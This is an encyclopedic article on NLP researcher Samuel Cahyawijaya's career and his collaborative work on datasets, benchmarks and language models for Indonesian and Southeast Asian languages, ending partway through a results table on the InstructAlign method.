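# Samuel Cahyawijaya's career and research on language models for Indonesia and Southeast Asia

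## Career, collaborators and honours

Samuel Cahyawijaya is an Indonesian researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can analyse and produce human language. Cahyawijaya received a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2024 and then joined Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models. Cahyawijaya's research deals mostly with the languages of Indonesia and the rest of Southeast Asia. It involves collecting text and images, testing how well existing models handle these languages, and looking for ways to improve the models that need few resources. Almost all of this work is collaborative, with some papers having three authors and one having more than ninety.

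Indonesia has a national language, Indonesian, and around 700 local languages, such as Javanese and Buginese. Many of these have over a million speakers each, according to *Faculty win EACL 2023 outstanding paper* (2023), a news item from MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Even so, most of them lack official support, including in digital applications. This is partly why many are endangered or dying out, and why their speakers have less access to good reading matter, banking, schooling and government services in their own language. Researchers call a language underrepresented when it has little digital text, few datasets and little research relative to its number of speakers.

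The shortage of text matters because a large language model (LLM), a type of neural network, first learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its developers then adapt it to follow requests. At each step through a training passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually does. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A model's ability in Buginese therefore has to come from the Buginese in its training text or carry over from languages with more text.

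Cahyawijaya's doctoral thesis, *LLM for Everyone* (2024), describes what researchers found when they added more languages to the training text of XLM-R, an earlier multilingual model. Results generally improved for the weaker languages, but eventually performance across all languages began to fall. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The effect is weaker in larger models, but that is little help to a volunteer group with a small computing budget.

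This work constantly refers to instruction tuning and benchmarks. Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on examples of requests and good responses. For example, developers might take the English sentence "Hello world, good morning!" and its Indonesian translation, and train the model to produce the translation when asked to translate the English into Indonesian. After training on many such tasks, usually with several wordings of each request, the model starts to handle tasks that were not in the examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models, such as a few hundred Balinese sentences that native speakers have marked as positive, negative or neutral. Without such a set, developers have no score to support a claim that their model handles Balinese.

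### From Bandung to Cohere

Cahyawijaya graduated in computer science from Bandung Institute of Technology in 2014. Research there from 2013 to 2015 covered avionics, real-time visual tracking and 3D computer graphics, according to Cahyawijaya's personal website. In 2013, Cahyawijaya took first place in the innovation category of the Imagine Cup, a technology competition for students, and in both data mining and debugging at Gemastik, an Indonesian student computing competition.

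Two ventures followed between 2014 and 2017. The company PT Devarta Kencana Indonesia worked on a tool for rapid software development, and the nonprofit foundation Yayasan Pelita Cakrawala Inspirasi built WeCare.id, a crowdsourcing platform for healthcare. From 2017 to 2019 Cahyawijaya worked in Indonesian industry, as a data scientist at UangTeman, a senior research engineer at Prosa.ai and a senior data scientist at Julo.

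Cahyawijaya moved to Hong Kong in 2019 and began working mainly on language research, first taking an MPhil, a research master's degree, at HKUST's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. The MPhil work covered efficient language models and languages with few resources. In 2020, during the degree, Cahyawijaya and several colleagues started IndoNLP, a community of researchers on Indonesian languages. Its early output included IndoNLU, a benchmark for understanding Indonesian text. Later projects turned from the national language to local ones, where the shortage of data is worst.

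Cahyawijaya began a doctorate in HKUST's Department of Electronic and Computer Engineering after finishing the MPhil in 2021. Pascale Fung supervised it and Daniel Palomar co-supervised. The examiners included Hinrich Schütze, an NLP researcher from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. In the thesis, signed on 31 August 2024, Cahyawijaya examines how well LLMs serve underrepresented languages and whose cultural values the models express, and proposes ways to improve coverage of those languages.

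By October 2024 Cahyawijaya was at Cohere. *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from that month on words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, lists a cohere.com address for Cahyawijaya. The team page of SEACrowd, a volunteer research community that builds data and models for Southeast Asian languages, gives the job title as Member of Technical Staff, which AI companies tend to use for both researchers and engineers. Cahyawijaya was still at the company in September 2026, when *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) described Cohere's newest translation model. Cahyawijaya's personal website has no news after December 2023 and still describes its owner as a third-year PhD student.

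Cahyawijaya continued working with research communities after joining Cohere. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025), a paper on collecting Southeast Asian images, lists Cahyawijaya's affiliations as Cohere, SEACrowd and IndoNLP. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) presents another large SEACrowd project, on adapting image-and-text models to a region. Cahyawijaya is also on SEACrowd's research steering team. Cahyawijaya's papers since late 2024 fall into two groups. The Cohere papers are about the company's own models and list Cahyawijaya as one member of a staff team, while the community papers are about Southeast Asia and often have Cahyawijaya as first author.

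### The people who recur

In NLP, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has often supervised it, but large projects don't always follow this custom. The stingray paper, for example, lists six of its seven authors as equal contributors. Where Cahyawijaya is listed first, it is safer to say that he led or co-led the paper than that he wrote it.

Cahyawijaya has repeatedly worked with Fung, Genta Indra Winata, Alham Fikri Aji, Ayu Purwarianti, Fajri Koto and Holy Lovenia. All six coauthored *NusaWrites* (2023), which built text collections for local languages of Indonesia, and *Cendol* (2024), a family of instruction-tuned models for Indonesian languages. Cahyawijaya is first author of both papers.

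Fung is the academic supervisor in this group, who supervised both Cahyawijaya and Winata, whose online *Curriculum* names Fung as doctoral supervisor. Fung is listed last on *IndoNLG* (2021), an early IndoNLP paper on generating text in Indonesian languages, and on Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung (2024), *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners*, a study of how far a few examples in a prompt can help a model with an underrepresented language. Cahyawijaya and Fung continued to publish together into 2025, after Cahyawijaya had left Hong Kong.

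Winata followed nearly the same path, with a computer science degree at Bandung and then a doctorate at HKUST, and came second in Gemastik's data mining contest the year after Cahyawijaya won it. Winata later worked at Bloomberg and then at Capital One, an American bank. Winata led *NusaX* (2023), a dataset in ten local languages, and *WorldCuisines* (2025), a benchmark of questions about pictures of food in 30 languages and dialects. The two had also worked together on dialogue systems before most of the Indonesian projects existed.

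Purwarianti, a computer scientist at Bandung Institute of Technology in Indonesia, coauthored *IndoNLG*, *NusaWrites* and *Cendol*. In 2025 Purwarianti led work on a dataset of dialogues and their summaries in Minangkabau, Balinese and Buginese, with Cahyawijaya and Aji among the coauthors. Seventy-three native speakers annotated the dataset.

Aji and Koto are both assistant professors at MBZUAI. Aji came there from industry and the University of Edinburgh, and Aji's *Curriculum Vitae* includes time on Apple's Siri team and at Kata.ai, an Indonesian company. In 2022 Aji led *One Country, 700+ Languages*, which explained to an international audience why Indonesia's languages are hard for NLP. Winata, Koto and Cahyawijaya were the next three authors. Aji now heads research steering at SEACrowd. Koto is also in the steering group and is secretary of SIGSEA, the special interest group for Southeast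 Asia within the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society.

Holy Lovenia leads SEACrowd and is president of SIGSEA. The ACL's online archive lists at least eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that she and Cahyawijaya wrote together. Lovenia is first author on some of them, including the 2024 paper that introduced SEACrowd's data collection. That paper has 61 authors, with Cahyawijaya last and Winata, Aji, Purwarianti and Koto in between. It is among the group's larger projects, but a count of Cahyawijaya's first-author papers would miss it.

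### Honours

Cahyawijaya received an individual award, the Hong Kong PhD Fellowship, from the territory's Research Grants Council in September 2021, and shared every paper prize with co-authors.

| Year | Honour | Awarded for | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hong Kong PhD Fellowship | Doctoral study | Cahyawijaya |
| 2021 | Honourable mention, NLP4ConvAI workshop | *XPersona*, an evaluation of multilingual chatbots | Team including Winata |
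| 2022 | Best Student Paper, DialDoc workshop | A method for dialogue that draws on knowledge without a search step | Team including Winata |
| 2023 | Outstanding Paper, EACL | *NusaX* | 14 authors, led by Winata |
| 2023 | Resource Award, IJCNLP-AACL | *NusaWrites* | 18 authors, led by Cahyawijaya |
| 2023 | Area Chair's Award, IJCNLP-AACL | An evaluation of ChatGPT | Team led by Yejin Bang |
| 2023 | Best Paper, SEALP workshop | *IndoToD*, a benchmark for Indonesian dialogue systems | Cahyawijaya and coauthors |
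| 2025 | Best Theme Paper, NAACL | *WorldCuisines* | 51 authors, led by Winata |

EACL and NAACL are the European and American conferences of the ACL, and IJCNLP-AACL was a joint conference with the ACL's Asia-Pacific chapter. SEALP is a workshop on Southeast Asian languages. Three of the prizes came in November 2023. According to Cahyawijaya's website, three of the group's four papers at that year's AACL won awards.

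HKUST's records of several of these awards list Cahyawijaya as the recipient without naming the coauthors. The entry for the *Area Chair Award (Language Modeling and Analysis)*, for example, omits Bang, who was the first author of the ChatGPT evaluation; Cahyawijaya was the second. The same award can appear on the CVs of a dozen or more coauthors. Aji's CV, for instance, includes the EACL prize and the AACL resource prize, both for papers Aji coauthored.

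*WorldCuisines* won Cahyawijaya's main honour since the doctorate. NAACL (2025) lists the 51 winners in the paper's own order, with Cahyawijaya thirty-eighth. That position does not indicate effort, because most of the list is alphabetical by first name. The prize is therefore weak evidence about any one contributor other than Winata and the few others at the top of the list.

The prizes are more informative about the group. Six of the seven paper awards went to a dataset, a benchmark or an evaluation, and the other, the 2022 workshop prize, went to a method of building a system. Reviewers have repeatedly rewarded the slow work of getting native speakers to write, translate and check sentences in languages for which little usable data existed.

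## Language data built by volunteer communities

In *One Country, 700+ Languages*, Aji, Winata and colleagues (2022) attributed the poor state of language technology in Indonesia both to a lack of data, which researchers usually blame, and to the field's limited understanding of how the country's languages vary. Cahyawijaya was one of the paper's six equal lead authors.

Javanese has 84 million speakers, a number comparable to Italian, but in November 2021 its Wikipedia held less than 50 megabytes of articles, compared with more than 3 gigabytes in Italian. Most local languages in Indonesia have no Wikipedia at all, and news sites, another possible source of text, mostly publish in Indonesian.

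Indonesia's languages vary in ways that more text alone would not address. The Javanese spoken in two cities can differ in more than half of its vocabulary. Javanese speakers also choose their words to suit the person they are addressing, with an everyday level called Ngoko and a polite one called Krama. People also mix languages, sometimes within a single word. *Ngetag*, to tag someone in a photo, joins a prefix from Betawi, a language of the Jakarta area, to an English verb. And because many of these languages are mainly spoken, their spelling is not fixed. Eastern Javanese speakers write "there is" as *ana*, *ono* or *onok* but pronounce all three the same way, so a program that works with whole words has to learn each spelling separately.

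To see how this affects software, Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to translate 29 simple sentences into four varieties of Javanese, then ran the translations through programs that detect a text's language. The table shows a few of the words and the share of sentences that two of the programs, FastText and CLD3, correctly labelled as Javanese.

| Variety | "I" | "how" | "not" | FastText | CLD3 |
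|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ngoko | inyong | priwe | ora | 7% | 76% |
| Central Ngoko | aku | piye | ora | 38% | 83% |
| Eastern Ngoko | aku | yo'opo | gak | 10% | 55% |
| Krama | kulo | pripun | mboten | 38% | 90% |

FastText recognised two of the 29 western sentences and eleven of the central ones. The paper attributes this to the programs being trained on Javanese Wikipedia, whose writers use the central dialect or Krama. The percentages are rough because the test used only 29 sentences and speakers from one town per region. Developers use such programs to find Javanese pages on the web, so a dialect the program misses will also be missing from the next training collection.

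### From a first benchmark to a regional catalogue

When IndoNLP started in 2020, many studies of Indonesian had never released their data, which made their results very hard to reproduce. Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues (2020) put together twelve tasks in *IndoNLU* to test how well a model understands Indonesian. They also released Indo4B, a large collection of Indonesian text, and the IndoBERT models they had trained on it. Cahyawijaya was one of four equal lead authors.

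*IndoNLG*, which Cahyawijaya led a year later, moved from understanding text to generating it and began to cover languages other than Indonesian. About a tenth of its training text was in Javanese or Sundanese, and it included translation tests for both. The tests used the Bible, one of the few texts available in both languages, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would handle everyday text such as restaurant reviews.

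Winata, Aji and colleagues (2022) built *NusaX*, a dataset covering ten local languages: Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Javanese, Ngaju, Sundanese and Toba Batak. Native speakers translated 1,000 Indonesian comments and reviews, each labeled positive, negative or neutral, into every language. Starting from Indonesian instead of English kept the topics local. Because the same sentences exist in all ten languages, plus Indonesian and English, the dataset also provides translation data for 132 language directions (12 × 11).

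The NusaX team hired at least two translators per language. Each candidate first translated three samples, and other candidates for the same language had to be able to understand the translations. The translators then corrected each other's work, and the team secretly deleted words from 5% of the sentences to see whether the checkers would notice. Most corrections swapped one word for another. In Sundanese, 55 of 100 sampled corrections replaced Indonesian words that the translator had left in, compared with 10 in Javanese. The team suspects this is because Sundanese speakers so often mix in Indonesian.

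Unlike NusaX, which created new data, *NusaCrowd* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2022) gathered existing datasets that were hard to find or use. Volunteers recorded each dataset's contents, licence and origin in a datasheet, which an NLP expert checked. A volunteer then wrote a dataloader, a short program that fetches the dataset and converts it to a common format, and two maintainers had to approve it. The project collected 137 datasets and 118 dataloaders for Indonesian and 18 regional languages, including 14 previously private datasets. About three-quarters of the datasets were text in Indonesian.

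*SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to all of Southeast Asia. The SEACrowd organisation opened its call for contributions in November 2023, and contributors met online every two weeks to sort out problems and discuss research ideas. By the time of the paper, they had gathered 498 datasheets and 399 dataloaders and persuaded owners to open three private datasets.

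SEACrowd's catalogue covers 980 of the region's 1,308 languages, but more than 700 of those have only one or two datasets, typically a word list or some unlabelled text. Only 23 languages have twenty or more. SEACrowd also examined the origins of 259 of the data subsets used in its tests and judged that about 70% lacked cultural relevance, meaning that their text or images didn't fit the life and customs of the people they were meant for. Many of these were machine translations from English.

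SEACrowd made any volunteer who collected 20 points a co-author. A datasheet for a public dataset earned 2 points and a dataloader 3, with bonuses for speech, images and languages with few resources. Datasheets for text datasets in the least-resourced languages earned 4 points each, so five were enough. Volunteers also earned points for reviewing other people's forms, which volunteers tend to avoid.

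### Scraped, translated and written text

Data must exist before it can be pooled, and for many languages someone still has to create it. In *NusaWrites*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of collecting it: scraping Wikipedia, translating Indonesian sentences, and asking native speakers to write paragraphs from scratch.

The project produced text in twelve languages: Ambon, Batak, Betawi, Bima, Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Makassarese, Minangkabau, Musi, Rejang and Sundanese. The comparison used Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau and Sundanese. Buginese has no translated text because the team found only one suitable translator willing to take part.

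Recruitment was hard. Of 892 applicants, 127 qualified and 83 agreed to work, and some of those later dropped out. They were paid more than Indonesia's average minimum wage, so "volunteer" fits the pooling projects better than this one. They translated 72,444 sentences, mostly tweets and hotel reviews, and wrote 57,409 paragraphs of at least 100 words on set topics. Checkers searched the web for plagiarism, and a program sent back any paragraph too similar to another.

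The team measured vocabulary with three scores based on the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a passage divided by its total number of words. A 20-word passage with 16 different words has a ratio of 16/20 = 0.8. Longer texts repeat words more, so a larger corpus would tend to have a lower ratio overall. Two of the scores avoid this by averaging the ratio over 20-word stretches, which overlap in one score and are separate in the other. The third is the average number of words it takes for a text's ratio to fall to 0.72.

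In Javanese and Sundanese, all three methods scored nearly the same, with translation slightly ahead. Translation also led narrowly in Madurese, and Wikipedia did in Minangkabau. The native writers' paragraphs had a clear lead only in Buginese, where they scored high and Wikipedia scored very low. The most frequent foreign words in the Buginese Wikipedia include Somme, Eure, Manche and Gironde, which are all French *départements*. Much of that Wikipedia consists of short, repetitive template articles, and a model can learn very little Buginese from them.

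The gap was wider on the cultural measure. Common English loan words made up about 0.1% of the words in the written paragraphs and 1% in the translations, but 5–15% in the Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese Wikipedias. The word "asteroid" alone appears about 251,000 times in the Minangkabau Wikipedia. The team also counted occurrences of 15 everyday words, such as *angkot* (a shared minibus) and the noodle brand Indomie. These appear 48 times in the Buginese paragraphs and never in the Buginese Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia text is longer.

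A low share of English words is indirect evidence of cultural content, and it partly results from the instructions, which required writers to use only the local language except for names. The counts of everyday words are more direct evidence, but they are small.

As a last test, the team trained a very small language model on each corpus and measured its perplexity on text from NusaX. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, the quantity that training minimises. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Models trained on the translations or the paragraphs did much better than models trained on Wikipedia. With equal amounts of text, the translations did slightly better than the paragraphs. Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that this is expected, because both NusaX and the translations come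 from social media and online reviews. The test therefore shows which corpus is closest to informal writing, which is how people mostly use these languages, but it is weaker evidence of which corpus is best overall.

The evidence favoring native writing over scraped text is strong for Buginese, where the scraped text is mostly templates, and modest for a language like Javanese. Many languages have no Wikipedia to scrape.

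### Photographs, crawled images and generated ones

Cahyawijaya co-led SEA-VL, SEACrowd's image project. He and his colleagues tried asking people for their own photographs, filtering images from the web, and generating images with AI.

Contributors uploaded photographs they had taken themselves, with captions in English and in their native language. At least two validators, who had passed a screening test, scored each picture's cultural relevance on a five-point scale. The scale ran from things unrelated to the region, such as the Super Bowl, to things unique to it, such as pad thai. If the two scores differed too much, a third validator also scored the picture. In 85 days the project collected about 10,000 photographs and accepted 8,018, with an average score of 4.38.

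Crawling relied on a filter. A neural network turns each image x into a list of numbers, λ(x), so that similar images get similar lists. The filter compares x with a set R of reference pictures already known to be Southeast Asian, and keeps it if

(1/|R|) Σ cos(λ(x), λ(z)) ≥ ρ,

where the sum runs over every picture z in R and cos is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for very similar lists. To set the threshold ρ, the team sorted images from three smaller collections into five bands by score. Annotators then judged 50 images from each band in each collection. In the top two bands, with scores of at least 0.545, about 85% were relevant.

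The team then ran the filter on 1.28 billion images from two large web collections, LAION and COYO. The filter kept 1.72 million images, and 1.27 million remained after the team removed duplicates. The photographs brought the dataset to 1.28 million images. The crawl took four days.

That total counts all the images that passed the filter, and annotators checked only a small sample. If 85% are relevant, roughly 190,000 images are not. The number of irrelevant images could be higher, because in the sample from COYO, one of the final set's two sources, the top bands scored only 82% and 78%, and the sample included nothing from LAION. The duplicate remover was also crude. Annotators agreed that only 49% of the flagged pairs they checked were duplicates, so it probably removed many distinct images. The team preferred it to a more accurate program that was about five times slower.

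Image-generation models depicted Southeast Asian culture poorly. The team asked four models for images of the region's dishes, heritage sites and traditions, using prompts such as "An image of people eating X". Annotators scored the results from 1 (irrelevant to the prompt) to 3 (correct). The best model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaged 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. Only one annotator judged each category, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone. The team left generated images out of the dataset, partly because of the models' licences. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

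People did better in one project and crawling did so well in the other mostly because of what the web contains. A photograph of a Balinese temple is useful whoever took it and whatever language they speak, and a billion images include plenty of them, so SEA-VL could discard more than 99.8% of the images it checked. But only someone who knows Buginese can write a Buginese paragraph, and few people have put such paragraphs online.

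The two comparisons also used different standards. NusaWrites measured the vocabulary of Wikipedia text without first filtering it for relevance, while SEA-VL filtered its pictures strictly and then checked only whether those left fitted the region. A filter as strict as SEA-VL's would have removed most of the French place names from the Buginese corpus but left very little text.

SEA-VL needed captions as well as images, and it ran into the same shortage as NusaWrites. The team tested four models on captioning images in five Southeast Asian languages. Two of the models did well in Indonesian, but most captions in the other languages were wrong or unnatural, and the models often produced English instead of Vietnamese. The project therefore used English for its automatic captions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend crawling to build large training sets and using people to build difficult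 test sets. That seems right for images, but for text in a language like Buginese, people are needed to build both.

### Whose data it is

Some researchers object to the whole approach, arguing that collecting data treats a language as a resource detached from the people who speak it. The usual reference for this argument is Steven Bird's *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). On this view, a bigger dataset can benefit researchers without helping speakers, who may never have asked for it. Aji and colleagues cited Bird and recommended judging each use of language technology by whether it benefits the local population. They added that NLP may be irrelevant in places where people do not see the internet as a basic need.

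The projects credit their contributors fairly well. SEA-VL required 200 points for co-authorship and gave more points for pictures from countries where its organizers expected fewer contributors, so 100 photographs from Indonesia were enough, or 50 from Laos. Cahyawijaya and colleagues say they designed this system because contributors to earlier projects had complained of getting no recognition. NusaWrites rewarded contributors mainly with wages. Up to 83 people translated and wrote for it, and the paper has 18 authors.

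Recruitment was less even. SEA-VL recruited through social media, mailing lists and its authors' networks, and 46% of the authors come from Indonesia. Despite the extra points, the accepted photographs include 3,242 for Indonesia and 1,542 for Singapore, but 157 for Laos and 12 for Timor-Leste. Validators, most of them Indonesian, did not have to come from the country in the picture and were instructed to look up anything unfamiliar on Google or Wikipedia. An Indonesian volunteer could therefore rely on a web search to decide whether a picture represented Laos, which is close to the problem described in the objection.

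Each dataset in NusaCrowd and SEACrowd still belongs to its original owner, and NusaCrowd keeps no copies. This protects the researchers and companies who made the datasets but gives a language's speakers no say, because they are rarely the owners. Speakers also had little say over how the work was done. The NusaWrites team chose the topics, which included folk songs and traditional houses but also panda conservation. In SEA-VL, anyone could submit or validate pictures, but the organisers chose who ran the experiments and did the writing.

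These projects partly meet the objection, because they are run largely by people from the region and pay or credit individuals better than a company scraping the web would. But they give the speakers of a language no way to decide what researchers collect and who may use it. This matters most for the 700 or so languages with one or two datasets in SEACrowd's catalogue, because a volunteer can earn points for registering a word list without speaking to anyone who uses the language.

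## The HKUST thesis on languages and values in language models

Researchers soon used IndoNLP's datasets to test commercial models. In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT on NusaX and 22 other datasets. OpenAI had published no benchmark results for ChatGPT at the time. The team sampled only 30 to 200 items per task, so the scores are rough.

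ChatGPT judged the sentiment of 84% of the English sentences correctly, 80% of the Indonesian, 78% of the Javanese and 56% of the Buginese. It never identified Javanese as Javanese, though it could partly understand it. It was worse at writing in these languages than at understanding them. Native speakers accepted 28 of 30 translations from Indonesian into English and 19 of 30 in the other direction. For Sundanese, they accepted nine translations into English and none from English. Sometimes ChatGPT answered in a related language instead of the one requested.

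In the doctoral thesis, Cahyawijaya asks whether LLMs serve languages equally well, whether they express diverse cultural values, and how to improve them in both respects. Cahyawijaya did much of the research behind the thesis with others. For example, InstructAlign, a method for adding languages to a model, first appeared in a 2023 paper written with Lovenia, Tiezheng Yu, Willy Chung and Fung.

### Testing 18 languages

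The first set of experiments covered Indonesian and 17 local languages, the smallest of which, Rejang, has about 350,000 speakers. The thesis counts all 18 as underrepresented. The experiments tested six LLMs. Four were fairly small, open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (BLOOMZ, Llama 3, mT0-XXL and Aya-101), and two were larger commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R, from Cahyawijaya's later employer, Cohere). In the local languages, the models labelled texts from NusaWrites by sentiment, emotion or topic, and translated sentences to and from Indonesian.

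The labelling score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and R is the share of the texts with that label that the model labels correctly. Each label counts equally in the average, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer.

In Indonesian, Command-R scored 91.8%. XLM-R, an older model trained on the task itself, scored 84.9%, and the four open LLMs scored only 45–50%. In the local languages, the open LLMs scored about 40%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.9% and Command-R 75.6%. Simple statistical classifiers, which long predate LLMs, scored about 67%.

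The comparison favours the classifiers, which had learned from labelled examples, while the LLMs got only an instruction in English. Still, someone in 2024 with a few thousand labelled Madurese sentences had little reason to use a small LLM. The commercial models' scores may also be too high, because those models may have seen the test sets in training. Cahyawijaya concludes that they had not, but this doesn't follow from his observation that there was no clear information about their training data.

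All six LLMs translated the local languages worse than phrase-based statistical translation, an older method that pieces together short stretches of text from translated examples. They translated better from each local language into Indonesian than in the other direction. Across all the tasks, the LLMs handled five close relatives of Indonesian, such as Banjarese and Minangkabau, about as well as Javanese and Sundanese, which are more common in training data. They did much worse in the other ten languages, including Acehnese and Buginese. Cahyawijaya infers that more text in a well-resourced language could help with a related language that has almost none.

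Larger models usually did better. mT0 improved markedly with size, but BLOOMZ showed no clear trend. Cahyawijaya's explanation is that BLOOMZ was probably never trained on these languages. If so, adding parameters helps little unless the model has been trained on at least some text in the language.

Native speakers also graded samples of the translations from A to D. In Indonesian, they rated the commercial models above the human reference translations. In Sundanese, only about 20% of the sentences from the best two models got an A or a B. In Minangkabau, even the best models got a D on about 70% of their sentences, and BLOOMZ and mT0-XXL got a D on every sentence. Grades were lower for languages with fewer speakers, though three local languages are too few to establish a rule.

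The LLMs did no better on the cultural tests. In one, they had to choose between two meanings of a figure of speech, and they got 52–58% right in Javanese and Sundanese, where guessing would get 50%. On Indonesian questions that depend on local customs, the best model, Command-R, got 72.8%. Figures of speech are a narrow measure of culture, and a model could fail on them just because it doesn't know the words.

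### Words that look alike

A model can also confuse two languages that it has partly learned. For example, *polisi* means "police" in Indonesian and "policy" in Malay. Cahyawijaya and colleagues built a benchmark, StingrayBench, around such false friends. It has 446 items on those and 259 on words that mean the same in both languages, and it covers Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog, Chinese–Japanese and English–German.

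To make an item, a native speaker writes a sentence containing the word. A speaker of the other language translates the sentence and then swaps the false friend into the translation, so a Malay sentence about the police would mention a policy instead. The model has to choose the sentence that makes more sense, or choose both if both make sense. In a second task, it has to classify the use of the word in a single sentence as correct or incorrect.

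If a and b are a model's accuracies in the two languages, its comprehension score is √(a² + b²)/√2. A model that is perfect in one language and always wrong in the other still gets 0.71, so the team also reports a bias score, which measures how far apart a and b are.

Several models scored 90% or more on the words with a shared meaning, but most were close to guessing on the false friends. The high scores may partly reflect the test's design. The correct answer for a shared word is always "both" or "yes", so a model inclined to agree would do well without understanding anything. The low scores on false friends are more informative, and in Indonesian–Malay they did not improve with model size. The models tended to do better on Indonesian–Tagalog, although Tagalog usually has less training data than Malay. The team suspects that Indonesian and Malay are hard to separate because they are so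 similar. Plentiful data in a closely related language may therefore help a model understand a language while making the two harder to tell apart.

### Values in 25 languages

The thesis's second question is about value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour fit human values, or measuring which values its answers express. Researchers often measure values by giving models survey questions written for people. Cahyawijaya argues that these surveys reduce values to too few dimensions, only six in one well-known scheme. His alternative is UniVaR, a neural network that turns a model's answers into a vector (a long list of numbers).

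For UniVaR, Cahyawijaya and his colleagues started with 87 values from established surveys and theories, such as individualism versus collectivism. An LLM wrote 50 questions about each, for example whether you would put your own needs or your community's first. After manual filtering, 4,296 questions remained, and four paraphrases of each brought the total to 21,480. The team machine-translated these into 25 languages and put them to eight LLMs, each in the languages it supports. They then machine-translated the questions and answers back into English, so that UniVaR couldn't simply recognise the language. This produced about a million question-and-answer pairs.

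UniVaR treats each combination of model and language, such as Aya-101 in Arabic, as having its own values. In training, the network g receives two random samples of answers from one combination, X₁ and X₂, and learns to give them similar vectors. Training minimises the average of

−log [exp s(g(X₁), g(X₂)) / Σ exp s(g(X₁), g(Y))],

where s measures how similar two vectors are, and the sum runs over Y = X₂ and samples from other combinations. The loss is low when X₁ is much closer to X₂ than to the rest. Two random samples deal with different questions in different words, so the network has to match them by something deeper. Cahyawijaya takes this to be values, but a model's habitual phrasing would help too.

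The team tested UniVaR on new questions and on 15 models, seven of which were not used in its training. The task was to identify the model and the language from a single question and answer, out of at least 127 combinations, so chance is about 0.8%. Picking the most common label among the 50 nearest vectors was right 20.4% of the time with UniVaR and 4.0% with the best of seven general-purpose text encoders. With a trained linear classifier, the gap was smaller, at 18.7% against 11.8%. Both comparisons give UniVaR an advantage, because its training task was almost the same as the test.

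On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, Chinese, Japanese and Korean answers lie near each other, as do German, French and Spanish ones. Indonesian and Malay answers lie near Arabic ones. Arabic is unrelated to the other two languages, but many speakers of all three share a religious tradition. English answers lie apart from these groups. The map broadly resembles one that social scientists have drawn from surveys of people.

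Individual examples are less convincing. Asked about taking an experimental vaccine, ChatGPT recommended vaccination as soon as possible in Chinese and advised seeing a doctor in English. The thesis presents this as a contrast between social responsibility and freedom of choice, but the English answer could just as well be a standard refusal to give medical advice. Cahyawijaya also suggests that training on translated text makes a model's values more alike across languages, but the thesis's own table of models lists SeaLLM, one of his two examples of models trained on natural text, as translation-heavy.

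UniVaR also can't distinguish cultures that share a language, such as those of Mexico and Spain, because it has only one label for each model's Spanish. Cahyawijaya acknowledges that questioning a model in a culture's main language doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of that culture. The map shows how models answer in Arabic, for example, which may differ from what Arabic speakers value. None of the 25 languages is a local language of Indonesia, so the experiments don't show whose values a model expresses in Javanese.

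Another worry is that UniVaR detects traces of translation. Chinese answers may read differently from Arabic ones even after machine translation into English. To check, the team gave English translations of European Parliament speeches to UniVaR and to Nomic Embed, the encoder they had built it from, and tried to identify the original language. Accuracy was 8.4% with UniVaR and 16.4% with Nomic Embed. When they put the sentences into a question-and-answer format like UniVaR's training data, accuracy rose to 17.1% and 21.7%. UniVaR is therefore less sensitive to translation than Nomic Embed, but still detects some traces of it.

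A second check used questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code. On these, UniVaR's accuracy in identifying the model and language fell from 20% to below 7%. Together, the checks make it unlikely that translation explains most of the result, at least for European languages. However, UniVaR could still be recognising each model's stock phrases on sensitive topics.

### Adding languages to a model

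The thesis's remedies all rely on cross-lingual alignment, which is how similarly a model treats words or sentences that have the same meaning in different languages. If a model connects a Balinese sentence with its English equivalent, it can apply what it learned in English to Balinese.

InstructAlign builds these connections by instruction tuning on about 2,000 translated sentences per language. One task trains the model to fill in missing words in a Balinese translation, given the English sentence. Another trains it to classify whether two sentences have the same meaning. The team also tried plain translation, which worked worst.

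Training a language model on new material tends to erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. InstructAlign counters this with replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Half of each training batch is new, and the other half is drawn from up to 100,000 stored examples from the model's earlier instruction tuning.

The team used a single graphics card to teach two small versions of BLOOMZ seven local languages, including Acehnese and Buginese. For comparison, they also trained each version, with the same replay, to fill in blanks in sentences in one language at a time. The table shows average F1 scores on labelling tasks. The InstructAlign rows show models trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

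| Model | New languages | English and Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 560 million parameters | 22.2 | 61.2 |
| with one-language training | 29.3 | 64.0 |
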